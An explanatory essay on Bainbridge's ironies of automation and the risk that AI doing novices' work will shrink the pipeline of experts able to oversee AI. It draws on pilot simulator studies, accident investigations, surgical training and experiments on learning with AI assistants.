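# Ironies of automation and the pipeline of experts able to oversee AI

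## What are the ironies of automation, and how do they reach the training of experts?

The ironies of automation are problems that arise when a machine takes over a task but people stay responsible for the result. Because the machine does the ordinary work, people get less practice, yet they are left with the unusual and difficult work that requires practice most. Bainbridge (1983) named these problems in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep an industrial process on target, but she also used some examples from aircraft cockpits. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper, according to Strauch's 2017 retrospective, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

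Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the argument because AI now does work that junior programmers, doctors and lawyers used to do. Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a system's work and can correct, override or stop it, which requires them to understand the work. The expert pipeline that trains these people consists of schooling, then entry-level work, then supervised practice. Entry-level work is the simpler tasks that employers give newcomers, which produce output and also train them. If AI does these tasks, the pipeline may produce fewer people who can tell when an AI has gone wrong. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, and Bainbridge argued for only some of them.

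### What Bainbridge argued

Strauch recounts that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems. Bainbridge thought this kind of plan defeats itself, because designers make mistakes too, and they still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. This arbitrary collection of tasks falls into two broad kinds: monitoring the automatic system and, if it is not working, calling someone more experienced or taking over.

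Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. He may make the plant oscillate, and will then find it hard to tell whether his instruments show a fault or the effects of his own poor adjustments. Operators also usually have to take over when the machine is already running badly.

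The operator also needs to know how the process behaves to diagnose a fault and invent a response. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. More important for the training of experts, Bainbridge held that it develops only through use, with feedback about whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees will understand little without a framework to fit it into, and they will remember little of it. She wrote of "some concern" that the automated plants of the day, watched over by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. She offered no data for this, and there can't have been much in 1983.

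Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in quickly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

Watching an automated plant is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth's in 1950, have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

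Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than he does. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, his judgement is a poor standard for checking them. She called this "an impossible task". That is perhaps too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A reviewer who does worse than the machine on average may also catch some of its errors, provided the two make mistakes on different cases.

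Reliability can make the human problem worse. Operators get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it when alarms go off all day, but almost none when the automation hardly ever fails. Bainbridge therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers an economic model of how this irony can arise. An organization in the model pays to keep its staff able to find errors, and it also has an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. A better checker reduces the value of extra human skill while the checker is running, so the organization spends less on skill. In a numerical illustration, the organization with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors in normal running, while the one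 with the worst catches 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the organization with the best checker catches 21.5 percent and the one with the worst catches 75.0 percent. These figures come from chosen parameters, not measurements of real organizations. The model adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that skill can decline without complacency, since the managers foresee the loss and accept it because practice costs money.

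Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She expected some readers to find the suggestion laughable, and recommended simulators as the alternative. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast, accurate reactions requires a more expensive, high-fidelity one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also found it ironic to drill operators in following written procedures when they are kept in the plant to think through situations the procedures don't cover.

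She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them using methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical writers now use separate words for the problems of Bainbridge's rusty expert and those of her later generations of operators. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, define deskilling as the loss of skills a person had already acquired, never-skilling as the failure to develop essential competencies, and mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by an AI's errors or bias. The plant operator who sets the process oscillating after years of watching it is an example of deskilling. A trainee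 doctor who always reads an AI's list of possible diagnoses before forming her own may never learn to form one, which would be never-skilling. An example of mis-skilling would be a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because an AI proposed a wrong one, then applies the AI's reasoning to the next patient.

Dropping the correct diagnosis is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This can happen even to people whose skills are intact. It becomes mis-skilling when the error persists and affects the doctor's later judgements.

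To find out whether any of this has happened, an examiner has to switch the AI off and measure unaided skill. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that a doctor who has lost the ability to recognise a disease may get the same score on such a test as one who never had that ability. Retraining should reveal the difference, because people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. A hospital may therefore be able to restore deskilled staff fairly quickly with refresher courses, but staff who never acquired the skill need the original training.

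Greengrass also doubts that seniority fully protects doctors. Doctors recognise diseases partly through "illness scripts", organised memories of how a condition typically presents, and a senior doctor may have no script for an unusual one. If the AI names the disease before the doctor tries to, the script may never form. Doctors may also ask for the most help with these unfamiliar cases, which would have taught them the most, though Greengrass says this proposition still needs testing.

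### From individual skill to a supply of experts

Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) expands on the generational point that Bainbridge made in a single sentence thirty years earlier. The first people to monitor an automated system learned their trade on less automated ones. They are often the keenest to automate parts of their own role, and they are comfortable as monitors because they already know the work. The system becomes fragile when their successors, who never did the routine work, take over the monitoring. An organization can therefore look well supervised for as long as the first generation stays, and evidence of trouble will tend to come late. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) warns that, with generative AI, the pool of professionals capable of high-accuracy work could also shrink just as demand for them rises.

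Set out in full, the pipeline argument has five premises:

1. Judging work takes skill that people gain by doing the work.
2. AI takes over the tasks on which novices learn.
3. Nothing replaces that practice.
4. AI will still need skilled human oversight.
5. AI cannot supply the missing skill.

If all five are true, there will at some point be too few people able to oversee AI. If any one is false, the conclusion does not follow, and if one is only partly true, the shortage may be smaller or come later.

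Bainbridge argued directly for premise 1, within limits. Her operators needed knowledge of the process to control it and diagnose faults, and she held that such knowledge comes only from use. She did not ask whether a person could learn to judge work without being able to produce it, as a good editor can judge a novel without ever having written one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the premise to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. They argue that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop an expert's foundational skills, and that a person without robust knowledge of the domain cannot take over when automation fails.

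Some of Bainbridge's case depends on conditions that are often absent from work with AI. Her operator may have only minutes, or less, to act, and she concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer reviewing an AI's draft contract can usually take an afternoon. The loss of fine timing and the missing half hour in the control room hardly matter to the lawyer, but Bainbridge's argument about knowledge that comes only through use still applies. The volume of AI output may also bring time pressure back. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that this volume is likely to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is beyond what experts can understand.

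The claim that AI takes the novices' tasks (premise 2) is mostly a later addition. Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the easy parts of a task and can make the difficult parts harder as a result, but she was describing one operator's job and wrote nothing about employers who no longer need beginners. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes that claim about teams that develop new products. If AI generates the ideas, simulates the consumers and drafts the communications, junior staff lose the work that develops tacit judgement, and the organization may be left with sophisticated users of AI output who cannot recognise when it is wrong.

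Bainbridge, if anything, disagreed with premise 3. She thought that plants could replace lost practice at a cost, and her remedies describe how. Macroresilience similarly suggests keeping the less automated setting as a place to train new operators. Gan and Gan include simulations and designed exercises in their model, and they cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. So the pipeline argument needs only the claim that employers, schools and professions mostly will not replace the practice, even though they could. The stronger claim, that replacement is impossible, looks too strong.

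Bainbridge did assert premise 4. She wrote that automated systems would always have substantial human involvement, because automating some operations costs more than the product justifies and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Neither reason shows that the human makes the system safer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess an AI agent's actions while it runs, because developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do or every way it might fail. The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and that organizations using these systems assign oversight to competent staff. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how staff are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. A legal duty of oversight also does not guarantee good oversight. *Faster AI,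 Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot perform the functions the policies expect of them.

Premise 5 is the newest, although Bainbridge came close to it. She observed that if a computer can generate the correct values for a display, it should be able to do the monitoring too, and the operator then needs some way to tell whether that computer is working. She also discussed computers that advise the operator, and objected that a person who follows advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She did not discuss whether a computer could replace expertise that no operator still had. AI researchers now pursue something close to this, called scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge alone. If such methods work for people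 without expert training, a shortage of experts might do little harm even if the other four premises are true, but the pipeline matters as much as before if only experts can use the methods successfully.

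## What happened to human skill in aviation and process control?

Airline cockpits have become steadily more automated since the early 1980s, about when Bainbridge's paper appeared, so aviation is a good place to check her warning. Researchers have measured working airline pilots' skill in simulators with the automation switched off. These studies provide fairly good evidence that trained pilots lose some skill when they stop practising it, but almost none on whether pilots who trained after automation ever gain it. Writers often conflate the two claims. The evidence from process control is thinner and comes mainly from accidents.

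### What trained pilots lose

Some flying skills fade much faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) builds on a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

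Casner and colleagues tested whether years of automated flying have a similar effect. They observed 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make) off. Even so, the pilots could still fly well by hand. With both systems off during the arrival, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 0 and 1 with full automation. The difference was not statistically significant.

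The same pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and tracks the aircraft along it. None had kept up this skill, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven of the sixteen misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. The pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. They had not forgotten how the equipment worked, since nearly all could still tune the navigation radios.

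The researchers also disabled the aircraft's warning system without telling the pilots and introduced instrument faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only eleven checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. Someone overseeing an AI could similarly notice that an answer is odd but use it without checking it against an independent source.

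About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the sixteen pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30 percent of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. This is plausible, but the sample was small, and less careful pilots may simply daydream more. No one had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study could not measure how much skill each had lost.

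Two larger studies looked at whether recent practice matters. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline just after their annual licence check. They flew an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated 22 percent of them tolerable but notably weak. Total flight hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, did not predict any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed, with a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours, or about a fifth of the variation.

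Ebbatson calculated many correlations, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance, but the airspeed result is unlikely to be. Its cause is less clear, because pilots decide partly for themselves how often to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may switch it off more often.

Comparing pilots by roster is cleaner, because long-haul pilots get few landings whether or not they like flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared long-haul and short-haul pilots whom one European airline had selected at random.

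| Group | Pilots | Mean age | Mean total flight hours | Mean landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

All 126 pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots followed the landing beam less accurately, despite having more flight hours than short-haul pilots of the same rank. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

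The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Their reanalysis of the same flights also found that 78 percent of short-haul pilots kept correcting small deviations on the vertical part of the approach, compared with 57 percent of long-haul pilots, who more often accepted a small steady error. Some of what looks like lost skill may therefore be a less demanding style of flying, though lack of practice could itself produce that style.

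Together, the studies support Bainbridge's claim that automation erodes operators' skills, but the damage is uneven. Long-practised hand movements get rusty, and recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. The decline of the thinking skills used in flying is a greater worry, though the evidence on it comes from a smaller sample.

### Pilots who trained after automation

This evidence doesn't show what happens to people who never learned to fly by hand, because airlines have hardly any such pilots. All sixteen pilots in Casner's study reported considerable early training in basic instrument flying. Strauch notes in his retrospective on Bainbridge's paper that commercial pilots still typically start on simple aircraft without automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes pilots first mastered the skill, and might not hold if pilot training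 changes.

In 1995 Veillette found that pilots of more automated aircraft controlled a simulator differently from pilots of less automated ones, especially when something had gone wrong. He also suggested that pilots who start out in highly automated cockpits might never get the chance to develop extensive manual skill. Friedrich, Lee and colleagues (2021) recount this work in *The influence of training level on manual flight in connection to performance* and describe research across the stages of training as limited. They compared ten first-semester aviation students, seven third-semester students and eleven licensed pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. This design can show how skill grows with training, but to find out whether newer pilots reach the standard of older ones, researchers would have to give different generations the same test at the same career stage.

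Ebbatson's thesis perhaps comes closest to such a comparison. Some of his pilots had spent years on older jets such as the Boeing 707, while others had flown highly automated aircraft for almost their whole careers. Pilots with more hours on the older types moved the controls somewhat differently, mainly when abandoning the landing, but they did not keep the aircraft closer to its path. This is mildly reassuring about later generations, but the evidence is weak because everyone in the sample had just passed a licence check and presumably all had begun on simple aircraft.

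Automation can also hide an existing weakness. Strauch describes the captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed his first flight examination as a first officer and again as a captain, both times after trouble with instrument approaches. A colleague told investigators that he usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. The aircraft's autopilot did not control airspeed, and on a snowy night without outside visual references he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. He had learned to fly before he used cockpit automation, so it did not prevent him from learning, but it let him work as a captain without having to fly instrument approaches by hand, which he did badly.

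### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 is the accident people most often cite as an example of lost flying skill. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. While the captain was resting, the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

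France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that neither copilot had called for the unreliable airspeed procedure or been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators attributed the violent control movements to startle and emotional shock, and thought the lack of training had made matters worse.

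This makes the accident a poor example of deskilling. Nobody had taught the copilots to hand-fly at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. Their case is closer to what the previous section called never-skilling, although it involved one specific skill that the airline could have taught in a simulator. All three pilots also had little recent practice. In the previous thirty days the captain had made three landings, the copilot in the left-hand seat two, and the copilot who was flying only one. But landing a jet takes different skills from handling one at cruising height, and nobody can say whether a better-practised pilot would have saved the aircraft.

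Casner's experiment allows a rough comparison with Flight 447, because one of the simulated faults made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but half of the sixteen went on to set off the warning between four and thirteen times. False airspeeds also badly confused experienced pilots in a simulator, even though they had no real danger to startle them. They differed from the copilot of Flight 447 mainly in their first reaction to the warning.

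Other causes had little to do with skill. The A330 did not directly show its pilots the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack), which determines whether the wing stalls. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action appeared to bring the problem back. Airbus and Air France already knew that the speed probes were deficient and had begun to replace them two days before the accident, as AVweb also reported. The European regulator had decided not to require the replacement.

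### Accidents in ships, pipelines and cockpits

Strauch, who used to work for the US National Transportation Safety Board, concludes that the ironies were still unresolved in 2017. His most telling evidence is an error that recurred over some thirty years. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed from its selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine people. In 2013 a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway in San Francisco about 20 knots too slow, and three people died. Each crew believed that the automatic throttle was controlling the speed. The airline in the San Francisco accident required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

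These crews only needed to look at the airspeed indicator in time, which takes no rare ability. The accidents are therefore stronger evidence for Bainbridge's claim that people monitor reliable machines badly than for her claim that they lose skill.

Strauch uses a cruise ship accident to illustrate Bainbridge's example of an oscillating plant. The second mate took over from an automatic steering system that seemed to be malfunctioning, and set the ship swinging until it leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. But the captain and staff captain had chosen unsuitable settings and left the bridge without realising their effect. The mate didn't know about the settings, and even a highly practised helmsman might have been confused.

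In process control, Strauch's main case is an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms went off almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours the operators blamed them on a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the land. Raising the pressure fixes a column separation, so they ran the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. Over 800,000 gallons escaped. The operators called in their supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had also predicted that supervisors could not rescue an operator if they had not practised or reviewed the relevant knowledge.

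Investigators found that the operators' simulator training had become routine and left them unprepared for a real rupture. Nobody compared them with operators who had more experience of manual control, so the case cannot show that automation had eroded their skill. Strauch reports no tests of nuclear or chemical plant operators comparable to the simulator studies of pilots. The evidence for Bainbridge's argument is therefore stronger for pilots than for the control room operators she was writing about.

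### Falling accident rates and the regulators' response

Flying became much safer over the same decades. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When Strauch wrote in 2017, the country's most recent fatal passenger jet accident was in San Francisco in 2013. He reports that accidents also declined at refineries and nuclear power stations, and credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. For example, aircraft now warn pilots of approaching terrain and of other aircraft on a collision course.

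The fall in accidents does not refute Bainbridge, since pilots could be getting worse at handling emergencies while emergencies become rarer, and the total number of accidents cannot separate the two effects. A better test would be whether the share of automation failures from which crews recover has changed. The fall does count against a gloomier reading of her paper, that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. In aviation, other improvements have more than made up for any harm from lost skill.

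Regulators have nevertheless taken the loss of skill seriously, though they have moved slowly. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a report on weaknesses in how crews manage automation. In a second report in 2013, it observed that pilots often "train themselves during unsupervised line operations", meaning ordinary flights with passengers. In early 2022 the agency cited persistent weaknesses in this area in draft guidance, as *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported.

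The FAA published the final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that November. It holds each pilot responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" and advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should take manual control for part of each shift. But it is only advice, and an airline may meet the underlying training rules in other ways. The FAA still listed the guidance as active in October 2025.

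Some of the American rules are binding. Since 2013 a new airline first officer has needed a certificate that normally takes 1,500 flight hours, whereas 250 could be enough before. Since 2019 airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and other upsets, and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, as the crew of Flight 447 had to. The hours rule mainly helps prevent never-skilling, because new pilots build up much of that time flying small aircraft themselves. It does little for a captain who has spent the past ten years watching an autopilot, and Ebbatson's results suggest that total hours are a poor guide to how well he would fly.

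Rules on recent experience address that problem more directly, but a pilot can satisfy them with very little flying. The left-seat copilot of Flight 447 had not landed an A330 in the eleven weeks before the trip, and he flew the outbound leg to Rio to keep his qualification current.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The skills that faded most in Casner's pilots resemble those needed to oversee AI. A person checking an AI's work also has to keep track of what it is doing, compare it with an independent source and diagnose what has gone wrong. Employers also face similar pressures. Strauch attributes limited training largely to the fact that it costs money and brings in no revenue. An airline that discourages manual flying and a firm that expects its staff to use AI for everything both do so because the machine does the job better on an ordinary day.

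But airline pilots have to pass flight examinations at least once a year, while few lawyers or programmers ever have to show they can still work without assistance. Errors are also easy to see in aviation. An aircraft has several altimeters to compare, and in Casner's study almost every pilot noticed each fault even with the warnings disabled. A mistaken legal argument from an AI can read just like a sound one, and there may be no independent source to check it against.

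Simulators are another advantage. They reproduce an aircraft closely, and an instructor can measure errors in feet and knots because everyone knows the correct path. A realistic exercise in judging a research result is much harder to build when experts disagree about the right answer. Even good simulators have limits. The pilots in Casner's sample who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the faults no better than the others.

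Perhaps the most important difference is that beginners in aviation still do the work themselves. Student pilots learn by flying, and airliners carry two pilots, so a junior one works beside a captain and takes turns at the controls. Regulation has largely kept premise 3 of the pipeline argument from coming true, because it obliges airlines and flying schools to preserve or replace the practice that automation takes away. Even so, pilots have lost some skill. Occupations that let AI take over beginners' work, with no licence that depends on doing it, would be trying something that aviation has avoided.

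## How do novices learn to judge work, and does AI assistance interrupt it?

According to premise 1 of the pipeline argument, people learn to judge work by doing it, as student pilots do when they fly the aircraft themselves. If so, lawyers, programmers and scientists need equivalent practice. Researchers have tested whether AI interrupts this learning in dozens of experiments in which people practise with AI and then take a test without it. People who let the AI do the work usually learn less than those who do it themselves, but people who use it as a tutor often learn as much or more. Hardly any of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a novice who trains with AI becomes an expert.

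### How practice produces judgement

In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) describes how law firms usually teach judgement. A junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up extensively, and the junior revises it. Because the junior has committed to an answer before seeing the corrections, each one shows her a specific fault in her own reasoning. After a few hundred drafts she remembers many cases, including her own mistakes, and a detail in a new draft can remind her of one that went wrong. Cline connects this routine to deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for working on tasks beyond one's present ability, with immediate feedback and a chance to correct the result.

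People seem to learn partly by struggling. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does while practising, from learning, which is what remains later and under different conditions. Learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder because the learner has to recall things and find her own errors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that an assistant that takes over the effortful parts of a task may also remove the opportunity to learn. The loss would not show in the finished work, which might well be better than before.

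The Dreyfus model is a well-known account of how practice turns a beginner into an expert. The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus divided the process into five stages, which Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, set out as follows:

1. Novices follow explicit rules about things they can recognise without experience, such as the vital-sign thresholds on a nurse's checklist.
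2. Advanced beginners also notice patterns they have met before, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain.
3. Competent performers choose a plan, which tells them what matters in a situation and what they can ignore. They also become more emotionally involved in the outcome.
4. Proficient performers see at once what matters, but still deliberate about what to do.
5. Experts act without deliberating, as long as the situation is familiar.

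In the model, experts have intuition, which includes an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong. An experienced nurse notices from a patient's breathing or colour that he is getting worse, often before the monitors register it. Someone who oversees an AI needs a similar sense to know where to look, because she can't examine every line of its output equally closely.

Other researchers dispute how experts do this. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that experts recognise stored patterns and use them to guide a deliberate search, and that the Dreyfus model badly underestimates how much they analyse. Some philosophers also think conscious thought is more common in expert action than the model allows. Rousse has defended the model against these critics in earlier papers. The dispute makes little difference to premise 1, since both accounts attribute expertise to long experience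 of cases. It may matter more for whether training can be shortened. If expertise consists largely of stored patterns, a course of well-chosen examples might teach much of it, whereas the Dreyfus brothers thought people had to be involved in the work and care how it turned out.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

Matt Beane, who studies how people work with robots and AI, watched surgical trainees lose much of their practice to a new machine. His *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes a trainee called Kristen. In open prostate surgery, she made the first incision and then worked beside the senior surgeon for most of two hours, both with their hands inside the patient. She led much of the operation under his guidance, and he let her do a little of the nerve sparing, the most delicate part.

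Six months later the hospital assigned Kristen to the same operation with a robot. The senior surgeon could do the whole procedure himself from a console. He wanted her to practise, but she would have been slower and made more mistakes, and he put his patient first. She was lucky to operate for fifteen minutes in a four-hour procedure, on easy steps such as cutting through fat. In her first independent job, an operation that should have taken three hours took her seven, and the patient lost about ten times as much blood as he would have under her mentor. Her chief of surgery told Beane that most surgeons who used the robots lacked the skill because they had only watched others operate.

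The robot let the surgeon work without an assistant, though it did not replace him or make any decisions. Kristen had been learning by assisting, so she lost practice without anyone having to decide to stop training her. Beane reports the same pattern in law firms that automate document review and in banks where software produces the market analysis, and he lists more than twenty other occupations. His evidence comes mainly from field observation, which is good for showing how trainees lose practice but can't measure how much skill they lose. Kristen's first operation is a single case, and Beane gives no test scores for trainees with more and less time at the controls.

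### Can people learn to judge without doing?

Surgery also depends on the hands, so watching might teach more in occupations where people mainly read and decide. Like the editor who has never written a novel, some successful football coaches never played at the highest level. Rousse and Scapini expect many future experts to resemble such editors and coaches. These experts, whom they call orchestrators, would direct AI systems, assess the results and answer for work they could not have produced themselves. The eight-year-old daughter of one of the two made a song in an afternoon with AI tools. She did not learn to compose, but she practised telling whether the lyrics expressed what she wanted. Rousse and Scapini concede that this kind of expertise is fragile, because it still depends on the expert pipeline.

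Coaches and editors show that a person can judge work at a level she could not reach herself, but not that she can do so without any practice. Most coaches have played their sport at some level, and most editors have written a good deal of prose. They also see many cases and find out how their judgements turned out, when the team loses or the book fails. A reviewer of AI output might learn in a similar way if someone regularly told her which outputs had been wrong. Without that feedback, she would learn little even from many cases.

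In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn as much about code by reviewing it as by writing it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some students worked with a coding agent, which edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code and extended it with help from only the chatbot.

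The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less. They did slightly better at extending it, apparently because they had started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage, they did worse. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted the instructions straight into the prompt tended to understand least.

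This counts against learning by review alone, though less strongly than the headline result suggests. The students answered most questions without their code in front of them, which favours people who remember typing it, whereas a real reviewer can look at the code. The gap did not persist on questions about how the site would behave if someone changed a piece of code, which are perhaps closest to a reviewer's job. The experiment also measured how well students understood one program, not whether they had become better programmers.

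### A randomized study of programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured what programmers learned from a new task. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin considered most relevant to overseeing AI-written code, and did not test writing code.

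The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person without AI scored higher than roughly three quarters of those with it. AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not finish both.

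The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. It does fit the account of learning from mistakes, because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot:

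| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
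| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors unaided | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Participants who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who had it do their debugging, and so skipped the work that teaches people to find errors, scored worst. But these groups are tiny, and the 86 percent comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the chatbot, so stronger or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

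More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they were novices only at Trio. The study shows that experienced programmers can finish a job with AI but learn less from it than they would have without AI. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who have no general knowledge of programming to draw on. The chatbot was also less capable than a modern agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because participants sometimes spent minutes working out what to ask the chatbot, and that thinking probably taught them something.

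### When AI supplies the answers

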